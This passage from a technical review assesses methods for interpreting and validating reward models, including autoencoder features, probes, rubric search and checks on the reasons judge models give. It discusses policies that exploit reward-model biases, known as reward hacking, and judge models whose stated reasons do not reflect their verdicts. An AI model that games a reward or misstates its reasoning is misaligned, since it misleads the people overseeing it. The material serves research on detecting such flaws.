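Newer reward models have superficial features too. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in two versions with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text. They looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, and set the top ten to zero in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong response, rose by 7.3 points on average. This is good evidence that those features affected verdicts. It doesn't show how much of the score depends on format overall, because Sun and colleagues searched only for features related to format.

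Their claim that format features sit mostly in layers 1 to 3 is less certain, because they searched only the first ten layers and would have missed any format features in later ones. They stopped there because their autoencoders, trained on the original Llama model, reproduced the reward models' activations badly in later layers.

Beigi and colleagues start with responses known to exploit the reward. They compute each feature's average contribution to those responses' scores and flag features that contribute over two standard deviations more than usual. This method can explain an exploit only when examples of it are already available. They also applied it to a reward function reconstructed from a policy's behaviour before and after training, not to the original reward model. As they acknowledge, several reward functions can fit the same policy, so a feature in the reconstruction may have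 no counterpart in the original.

#### Reasons to doubt a feature

Poor reconstruction is the easiest problem to detect. Even in the ten layers that Sun and colleagues considered reliable, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points with no features removed. A validator who edits the reconstruction should compare the resulting score with the score from the unedited reconstruction, not with the original score. Subtracting one feature from the original activations mostly avoids the problem, because it leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

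Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder's features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. They mostly found the most common features. A validator may most want to find a rare feature, since a policy trained against the reward model can make it common.

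Readable labels are weak evidence as well. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights, which has learned nothing.

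These results concern language models in general, and they matter less for a narrow claim about a score. If removing a direction lowers the scores of new responses that contain web addresses, and removing random directions of similar strength doesn't, then that direction affects how the reward model scores those responses. This holds even if another autoencoder would have divided the activations differently.

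It is worth checking whether a second autoencoder would find the same feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test, developed on images, in which researchers train another autoencoder from a different random start, find the feature that most closely matches the original, and compare the effects of removing each. Since one autoencoder may split a feature that another keeps whole, they also try combinations of up to eight features. Splitting can also mislead a validator who removes features one at a time. If five features respond to parts of a web address, removing any one may hardly change the score, and the validator could wrongly conclude that web addresses don't matter.

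A label can also describe the wrong property. Shi and colleagues looked for safety features by comparing how active each feature was on preferred and rejected responses:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C),

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are its total activity on each side and C keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features were to safety. On 500 random features, its ratings matched people's exactly more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points out of five.

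But GPT-4o and people could agree about a feature and both misunderstand it. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet by the formula its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred, safer responses. The feature may respond to the topic of harm, including in responses that explain why a request is harmful. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity in chains of reasoning. Its high-reward examples were longer than its low-reward ones, so a feature that separates them might respond to good reasoning, to length or, as the title suggests, to whether the solution is complete.

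The formula also leaves out the reward model's score, so a feature that separates the labelled responses can rank high even if it has no effect on the score. When Shi's team dropped the 4% of training pairs that fitted the safety features worst and trained again, accuracy on RewardBench's safety prompts rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a small reward model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a larger one. Dropping pairs at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%. This is evidence that the features can help find bad labels, but only removing the features from the original reward model would show whether its scores depended on them.

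### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a response from the reward model's activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark of probes for six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each property, they freeze the reward model, take its activations at the end of the response, and train a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled examples. The benchmark score is the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 other examples. An easy version has two labels for each property, and a hard version has three.

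No reward model did well on everything. The best average for an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the easy version was 79.6%, against 75.2% for a baseline built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some results look odd. Five reward models, with two to eight billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. That would happen if 90.9% of the test responses had the same label and the probes nearly always predicted it. Another reward model's probe scored 72.6% on coherence on the easy version but 21.4% on the hard version, which is worse than guessing among three labels. The probe probably failed to train properly, in which case its score is weak evidence about the reward model. Reporting the accuracy of always choosing the most common label would help readers spot both problems.

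#### Information that the score ignores

A probe can detect a feature perfectly even if that feature has no effect on the score. Suppose a reward model has two final activations, one for quality and one for verbosity, and its score is the quality activation plus zero times the verbosity activation. A probe could read verbosity from the second activation without error, but changing that activation wouldn't change the score. How much a linear probe's direction p affects the score depends on w·p, where w is the vector of weights on the final activations. The same is true of a direction removed to correct a bias.

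*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a control for this. Researchers remove the autoencoder features that the probe relies on, then the features the model's output is most sensitive to, then an equal number of random features. If removing the probe's features changes the output no more than removing random ones, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

The same problem affects what Huo and colleagues call inference-time probing, which is meant to show which properties a particular score relied on. They group the activations of labelled responses, find the centre cᵢ of each group, and measure the distance from a new response to each centre:

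distance = ‖h − cᵢ‖.

They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the score depended on harmlessness. A request for instructions to build a pipe bomb is indeed close to those centres. But the distance formula doesn't include w, so the distance would be the same even if the reward model gave harmlessness no weight. The distance measures how much the response resembles the harmlessness examples, and can't by itself show what the score depended on.

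Distance may still be useful as a warning that a response is unfamiliar. Huo and colleagues ran PPO while discarding every response that was far from all the centres. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% without the filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. Each figure comes from one training run.

#### Do probes predict training results?

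Huo and colleagues also claim that MRMBench predicts how well training with a reward model will work. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models and five amounts of data, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, then trained a policy with each using PPO. For every property, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8.

If that held generally, probe accuracy would be a better predictor than held-out accuracy has been with PPO. But these ten reward models differed only in size and amount of training data. More data probably improves probe accuracy, held-out accuracy and the policy together, so almost any measure of quality might correlate with the results. A stronger test would compare probes with held-out accuracy on reward models trained on equal amounts of data but with different flaws.

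### Dividing the score among parts of the network

Most reward models are transformers, which pass activations through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total, and the final score comes from that total at the last token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, released a software library that uses this structure to divide up the score:

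score = w·e + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + c,

where e is the initial representation of the text, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the attention part and the MLP in layer l. (This treats a rescaling step before the score as part of w.) The library can also apply w to the running total after each layer, to see where the gap between two responses appears.

Nadaf tried this on about 695 RewardBench pairs with two reward models, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. Skywork reached half of its final gap about nine-tenths of the way through the network, and ArmoRM reached half of its own earlier and less consistently. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a form that w can't extract, because training fitted w to the last layer. So the result doesn't show that Skywork computes its preference late.

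In both Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors to the score for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. To test whether large contributors were also necessary, Nadaf used patching, which replaces each part's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one and recomputes the score. Patching takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for dividing the score among the parts. The two methods ranked the parts differently, with an average correlation between rankings of −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

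On one pair about helpfulness, Skywork's last MLP contributed 5.6 points to the gap, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP had an effect of 30 points. Nadaf attributes the difference to other parts of the model, which can compensate for a missing late MLP but not for a damaged first layer.

Compensation can't be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because only the rescaling step and w come after it. Another cause may be that the library copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, the copy never reaches its last token, and replacing the last MLP's output elsewhere can't change the score. The 30-point effect is also suspiciously large, since the average gap between responses to helpfulness prompts was 6.4 points. The replacement may have corrupted the input to every later layer.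 Using pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words would reduce both problems.

The correlations also come from only six comparisons, one pair for each of three kinds of prompt in each model. They are a reason not to treat a part's contribution as proof of its importance, but they are too few to establish how often the two measures disagree.

The library's tests for bias are smaller still, with one to three pairs for each bias. They report Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. For sycophancy, d was −5.82 for Skywork and −11.92 for ArmoRM. Each figure comes from only two pairs, so its size is weak evidence that the model strongly penalizes sycophancy. Changes in score of −5 and −6, for example, would give a d of −7.8 just because they are close together. The test for repetition used one pair, so the standard deviation was zero and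 d was infinite. Nadaf calls the supplied pairs diagnostic rather than statistical and recommends at least 30 for each bias. Fein and colleagues used far more questions and found that newer Skywork models often agreed with users' wrong suggestions.

Another tool in the library uses pairs of responses to find a direction for a concept, then adds that direction to the activations. In Skywork, adding one unit of the "agreement" direction raised the score by 1.00 point, which seems inconsistent with the result for sycophancy. "Confidence" raised it by 0.77 and "hedging" by 0.71, although the two should be near opposites. The directions may share a component that isn't reflected in their labels, such as the difference between good and poor responses. A validator could test this by removing the shared component and checking whether confidence and hedging still raise the score.

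## Describing a reward model's preferences in words

Looking for features inside a reward model requires access to its weights, and somebody still has to work out what each feature means. A validator can instead treat the reward model as a black box. This means collecting its scores for many pairs of responses and looking for written criteria that would lead to the same choices. The criteria may form a rubric, which is a written list of standards for judging a response, or a set of named features with weights. (Developers can also use a rubric as the reward model itself, as in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026).)

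### Searching for a rubric that reproduces the scores

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method from OpenAI named ARGO. Besides the reward model, it uses one language model to write rubrics and another to apply them as a judge. The judge is a reasoning model that stays fixed throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer proposes several rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
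2. The judge compares pairs of responses using each rubric, and ARGO measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the writer likelier to produce rubrics like those that matched best.
4. A review of what worked and what didn't goes into the writer's next prompt.

ARGO compares probabilities, not just verdicts. If the reward model gives the first response a probability p of winning and the judge gives it q, the divergence for that pair is

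p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and the best rubric has the lowest average. Suppose the reward model gives a response an 80% chance. A judge that says 60% incurs a divergence of 0.09, one that says 95% incurs 0.14, and one that says 20% incurs 0.83. A rubric can therefore lose ground by making the judge too sure of the right answer.

For one of the reward models, the rubrics became simpler as training went on. Early rubrics included rules such as capping the overall score of a response that cited an invented reference. Later ones gave each criterion a percentage weight, and the most accurate ones dropped most of the caps and weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Simpler rubrics are easier to read, but they explain less of the model's preferences because how the judge weighs the criteria against each other isn't written down.

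### What the rubrics revealed

OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

| Issue | Rubric for the general users' reward model | Rubric for the experts' reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Values concrete output such as code, lists and names highly, even with minor inaccuracies | Penalises invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email |
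| The user's premise | Accepts it and confirms it in a confident tone | Discourages excessive validation |
| Missing information | Penalises refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers one targeted question to a half-answer |
| Extras | Rewards unrequested suggestions when they are relevant | Penalises menus of options and tips that overshadow the answer |

Sodhi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on the general users' reward model could learn to deliver exactly what people ask for, with errors that only a careful reader would notice. The experts' and general users' rubrics may not differ because of taste alone, since the two groups saw different prompts and responses. The researchers also didn't edit responses to check individual criteria. A validator could test the claim about premises by adding a false premise to a prompt and comparing the scores of a reply that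 accepts it and one that corrects it.

ARGO also described a reward model for web pages, trained on human ratings of how pages looked. Each pair of pages had the same content with a different design. The resulting rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the page with the stronger layout even though its buttons were broken. It may have learned exactly what the raters were judging, but using it alone to train a model that builds web pages would be a problem.

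### How much of the scoring a rubric accounts for

A validator can test a rubric much like a reward model, using held-out pairs that played no part in the search. The judge applies the rubric to each pair, and the validator counts how often the judge picks the response that the reward model scored higher. This measures how closely the rubric matches the reward model's preferences, not whether those preferences are good.

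For the general users' data, Sodhi and colleagues report that rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when ARGO trained them on the reward model's labels, and about 64% when it trained them on the users' original labels. Their main text defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model, but the appendix with this comparison doesn't repeat which labels each figure refers to. The meaning of the gap depends on that:

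- If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, the rubrics trained on user labels were at a disadvantage, since their training target was different from the test.
- If each figure measures agreement with the kind of label used in training, disagreement among users may have held down the 64%.
- If both figures measure agreement with users, learning from the reward model produced a better description of what users prefer.

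The researchers suggest that the reward model smooths over noise in users' choices, which gives the rubrics a cleaner signal. That is plausible, but the figures are not good evidence that rubrics trained on the reward model's labels predict people's choices better.

If 76% is agreement with the reward model, the judge disagrees with it on about one pair in four. A judge that knew the reward model's choice on 52% of pairs and guessed on the rest would do equally well. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the reward model could easily have ranked two responses with nearly equal scores the other way. Many disagreements on pairs with a large gap in score would be more worrying, since the reward model would then be responding strongly to something missing from the rubric. A validator can check this by reporting agreement separately for small and large gaps.

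The missing criterion could also be one that rarely applies. For example, a rubric for the hypothetical reward model that favours fabricated references could omit that preference and lose at most about one point of agreement on ordinary test pairs. Testing the rubric on responses from an optimised policy would make the omission much easier to notice.

High agreement can also mislead. A capable language model with no rubric would probably agree with a decent reward model more often than chance by choosing the better response. Accuracy rose as ARGO's rubrics improved, so their content made some difference, but Sodhi and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy without a rubric, which would show how much of the 76% the rubric contributes. Even with that baseline, the rubric could name the wrong criterion. If longer answers in the test pairs are usually more thorough, a rubric based on thoroughness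 will predict the choices of a reward model that scores answers only by length.

### Estimating weights for a fixed list of features

Instead of searching for criteria, a validator can start with a list and estimate how much each item affects the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in a large preference dataset from Anthropic for 19 yes-or-no features. Two were features that the dataset should teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were features that a reward model might pick up unintentionally, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a linear regression,

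r(x, y) = α(x) + Σ βₖfₖ(x, y) + error,

where fₖ is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, and βₖ is the number of points that go with the feature when the other listed features are equal. The term α(x) absorbs the arbitrary offset for each prompt.

Revel's team compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores covered similar ranges, so a difference in scale alone does not explain the change in harmlessness. Comparing models trained with and without Anthropic's dataset also helps separate the effect of that dataset from the effects of other training. For example, the first model already rewarded eloquence.

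The second reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, even though these pairs came from the dataset it had trained on. Many of the human labels may be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice only 34% of the time when both reward models disagreed with that choice, compared with 86% when both agreed with it. Those percentages appear to exclude the 73% of pairs for which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. For those excluded pairs, the two intended features, as GPT-4 Turbo labelled them, can't explain the reward model's choices. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed with the language model that assigned them, and warn about the circularity of using one language model to assess another.

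A regression weight can reflect another property that correlates with the feature, so the team also reworded 1% of the pairs. The rewording lowered the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

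Dividing features into intended and unintended also takes judgement. Protecting privacy was one of the 17 unintended features, but few developers would want to remove a reward for it.

### What the data contain and what the model learned

A reward model can have a strange preference because people expressed it in the training data, or because the model generalised badly from reasonable choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, study the data directly. They distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the two responses in each pair differ, from those that annotators express in their choices. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels can't show whether people like formality.

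Their method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder represents this difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep a description only if it predicts the feature's activity on other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

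The team found conflicting preferences across seven datasets. Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, but the largest effect in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, was a preference against informality. Jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other response gave the user something harmful. Developers commonly combine such datasets, so a single rubric for the resulting reward model might describe a compromise that matches no group of annotators' preferences.

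In another dataset, Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. The annotators were probably not hostile to environmentalism, since 75% placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read some examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise irrelevant content, or it might penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it. The data can't show which it will learn, but using the trained model to score responses to questions about sustainability would.

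The features predict preferences well on some datasets and poorly on others. Movva's team compared them with reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B, using AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on Anthropic's dataset, the one Revel's team used. Movva's team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so these results are weak evidence about reward models for such tasks.

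These percentages compare how well the features and the reward models predict human choices, so they don't measure how faithfully the features describe a reward model. Features and a reward model could predict human choices equally well while being right about different pairs. Testing whether the features describe a reward model would require using them to predict that model's own scores.

Some Community Alignment annotators had explained why they preferred a response, so the features could be checked separately against human reasons. In 60.4% of cases, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The features therefore partly capture people's stated reasons, although the high rate for random features suggests that the matching was lenient.

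### Testing proposed reasons with edits

ARGO tests a whole rubric at once, so a false criterion can go undetected if the rest of the rubric predicts well. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed reason separately. It trains a language model that is given two responses, and which one the reward model scored higher, to write short reasons for the difference, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

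Another language model then makes two edits to test each reason. It adds the property to the lower-scored response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower the score. Reasons that pass both tests become preferred examples for training the explainer further, and the rest become rejected examples. The finished explainer can propose reasons for new pairs without edits, but a validator would still need to edit the responses to confirm those reasons.

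After this training, 38% to 48% of reasons passed both tests across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, while 35% to 38% of the reasons GPT-4o wrote directly passed. A reason passes a test if the score changes in the right direction by any amount, so a quarter of reasons would pass both tests if edits moved scores up or down at random. Passing both tests once is therefore only modest evidence for a particular reason.

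The edits can also change more than the property being tested. One proposed reason for the preference was that the better response invited the user to say what kind of wave they meant. To add this invitation to the other response, the editor replaced an irrelevant question about waves on the moon with a question about the type of wave, and that response's score rose by 2.47 points. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.31, so much of the rise may have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

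He and colleagues also report "preference prediction accuracy" of 82% to 92%. A judge sees one reason and the two responses, and picks the response that fits the reason better. But the explainer wrote that reason after seeing the same two responses and learning which had scored higher. The test therefore shows that the reason describes a difference between these responses that favors the higher-scoring one, which is much easier than predicting the reward model's choice on a new pair. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a similar check for a multimodal method, keeping a rubric only if it recovers the preference it was written to explain. The paper describes this check as a weak safeguard.

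In the best case, 91.6% of reasons pointed to the higher-scored response, but only 48.4% passed both edit tests. If both percentages cover the same reasons, at least 43% of the reasons pointed to the higher-scored response but failed one or both edit tests.

He's team also combined the reasons for 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of one reward model. The list includes both answering directly with little digression and going beyond the question to give background and wider implications. The model may have both preferences, on different prompts, but without a rule for when each applies, the list could be used to explain either verdict after the fact. Testing the list as a rubric on held-out pairs, as ARGO does, would show whether it predicts verdicts.

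### Using a description to change the model

If a description has identified an unwanted preference, a developer should be able to use it to change the reward model's behaviour. Movva and colleagues tried this with the preference against refusals on Arena. They swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where that feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the Safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the original reward model had learned to disfavour refusals from the labels. But the new reward model still got more than half of the Safety part wrong, so the result is weaker evidence that it judges safety well.

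He et al. corrected reward models by adding suspected biases, such as padding and overconfident wording, to rejected responses and training on the results. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data. They did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether the corrections would stop a policy from exploiting these biases or lead it to exploit others.

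Sodhi and colleagues say it is also unclear for ARGO how reliably a developer can get a better policy by editing an unwanted criterion out of a rubric. They propose editing the rubric, training a policy with a judge that uses it, and checking both the targeted behaviour and any new failures. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested shows why checking for new failures matters, since it shortened answers but also made them less accurate. The experiment would also need a policy trained with the unedited rubric for comparison, because a judge that agrees with the reward model on only about 76% of pairs could produce a different policy than the reward model would, even without any edit.

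## Checking the reasons that generative reward models give

A generative reward model gives reasons for its verdicts, so a validator can read them instead of inferring from scores what the model rewards. But the reasons may miss what makes one response better, or have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Researchers test whether the reasons are good by comparing them with reference reasons, most of which come from human annotators. To test whether the reasons reflect how the model decided, they change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether the model mentions it.

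### Counting the human reasons that a model finds

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, define rationale consistency as the share of human experts' reasons that a model also gives. They took 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3, a dataset whose annotators explained their choices in writing, and used GPT-5 to split the explanations into separate points. It kept specific faults that the annotators had found and dropped general remarks such as "better overall". Each example has three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

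The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the model's reasons covers it. A vague reason, such as calling a response illogical without saying where, earns 0. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human point, so one broad reason can't match several. If S is the highest total that any such matching gives, then

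rationale consistency = average of S / (number of human points).

In one example, a user wants advertisements for something called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B, and their explanations contain four points:

- Response A never names the product.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
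- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, chose B, so a test of held-out accuracy would count both as correct. o3-mini's reasons were that B labels its advertisements as under 100 characters, uses emoji and separates the options clearly. None of these matches a human point, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. It had relied on B's heading as evidence that B kept to the limit, without checking the length. o3's reasons covered every point except the hashtags, so it scored 3 out of 4.

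Across 19 language models, more accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, with large exceptions. Although o3-mini and o3 had similar accuracy, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was also much less consistent than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal it will pursue later. Nothing about o3-mini's verdict on the advertisements suggests a hidden goal. Lai's team uses the term "spurious correctness", which describes the problem better.

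Two checks suggest that the ranking of models is fairly stable. Using DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen model to compare the lists hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.983). The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The first check shows only that two language models agree about what counts as a match, not that people would agree with them.

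The size of the score is harder to interpret. It measures the share of human points that the model found, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the model's reasons are bad. A valid reason that the annotators overlooked doesn't raise the score, and an invented reason lowers it only by taking up a place on the list. With a limit of five reasons, a model can score at most 5/7 on an example with seven human points. The human points also combine comments from several annotators, so a single expert might score well below 1.0.

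Some of the points are not reasons for the verdict. Response B won, but its failure to include the idea of playing in advance is a fault, so a model that listed only its reasons for choosing B would lose a point for not mentioning this fault. Rationale consistency is therefore closer to a test of how well a model spots the faults people notice.

### Looking for the decisive reason

Lai and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether the model identified what decided the comparison. They give Gemini 3 Pro a reference judgement for each pair. It picks out the decisive factors in the reference, checks whether the reward model explicitly named them, and answers yes or no. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts that fail this check. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the verdict is right and the reasons pass:

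fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

Despite its name, this score measures agreement with a reference judgement, not fidelity to what produced the verdict.

Lai's team compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a larger model trained for judging. The figures are for HelpSteer3.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Spurious correctness | 40.0% | 59.0% |
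| Fidelity score | 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% | 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% |

Their accuracy was also within a point on RewardBench 2 pairs and PPE's human preferences, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to avoid RRM-32B.

The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy earned 1 when the reward model preferred its response to one from another language model, and −1 otherwise. A length limit could also turn a win into a loss. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, so that policy was learning the wrong behavior rather than just learning slowly.

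Poor reasons are a plausible explanation, but the two reward models also differ in size and training, and this is a single pair.

### Does the fidelity score predict training results?

Across all the reward models they used for training, Lai and colleagues report that policy results correlated at 0.947 with the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and at only 0.366 with accuracy. If that held generally, the fidelity score would predict PPO results much better than accuracy has for scalar reward models. But the correlations appear to be based on seven reward models, RRM-32B and the six in this table. The last column is the policy's average over eight tests, on which the original Qwen3-8B scored 53.9.

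| Reward model | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

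For these six, the correlations calculated from the published figures are 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of RRM-32B, which was fairly accurate but produced a failed policy. Validators want to foresee such failures, so this one shouldn't be ignored, but a single failure can't show how reliably a low fidelity score predicts others. Without RRM-32B, the fidelity score leads by more on the other two benchmarks, with correlations of 0.81 against 0.66 for accuracy on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 against 0.65 on PPE.

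The table gives mixed evidence on whether a higher fidelity score leads to a better policy. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts lowered its fidelity score by more than four points, yet the resulting policy did slightly better. However, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasons led to a better policy than two 14-billion-parameter models that were more accurate but had lower fidelity scores. The differences between policies are all under one point and may be noise.

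The best evidence comes from comparing reward models of the same size trained with and without reasons. Training on reasons raised the policy's average by 2.1 points for the smaller model and 2.3 for the larger one, with all other settings the same. But the model trained on reasons also received more information, because it learned from a reference judgement that Gemini 3 Pro had written for each training pair instead of a single label. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning from a stronger model.

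The gains were also uneven. With the smaller reward model trained on reasons, the policy's score rose from 26.5 to 59.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, but fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of instruction-following.

In all these runs, the policy received only a reward of 1 or −1, never the written reasons. Good reasons could therefore help the policy only if they improved the verdicts or were a sign that the reward model was already judging well. A reward model that learned to write the expected reasons but reached its verdicts in some other way would get a higher fidelity score without becoming better at training the policy.

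### Where the reference reasons come from

The fidelity score also depends on the quality of the reference judgements. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' written comments into one judgement. RewardBench 2 and PPE have labels but no comments, so Lai's team told Gemini which response had won and asked it to explain why. They instructed it to attribute the result to minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference.

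This procedure produces a reason for every label, including the mistaken ones. If a Chatbot Arena voter picked a response on impulse, it still produces a sensible explanation, one the voter never considered. The HelpSteer3 results are the best evidence about human reasons because their references at least start from what people wrote.

Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether each model's reasons matched the references, although it was one of the models being compared. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%) and the highest fidelity score on two. On PPE, it was less accurate than RRM-32B, but its reasons matched the references for nearly all its correct verdicts. A model is likely to agree with its own judgements, which makes Gemini's lead unreliable. This can't fully explain the low rates, since GPT-5 in its thinking mode had the second-lowest rate on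 every benchmark (11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%).

The researchers checked Gemini's matching against human annotators on 53 examples from HelpSteer3. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the share of true matches it found with the share of its claimed matches that were right, was 0.904. If about 60% of the examples were true matches, as Qwen3-14B's results suggest, answering "match" every time would score 0.75. Gemini did clearly better, though on a small sample. The annotators took the reference judgements as given, so the check did not test whether those judgements were good.

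A preference can also have several good reasons. Someone might reasonably prefer the second set of advertisements for naming the product or for keeping to the limit, and a strict comparison with one reference could reject either reason. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it matters little in practice, because strong models from different developers have low rates of spurious correctness. Those rates may be low because most pairs have one clear deciding reason, or because strong language models write similar judgements and one of them wrote the references. Having several people explain the same choice independently, and accepting a match with any of their reasons, would help separate these possibilities.

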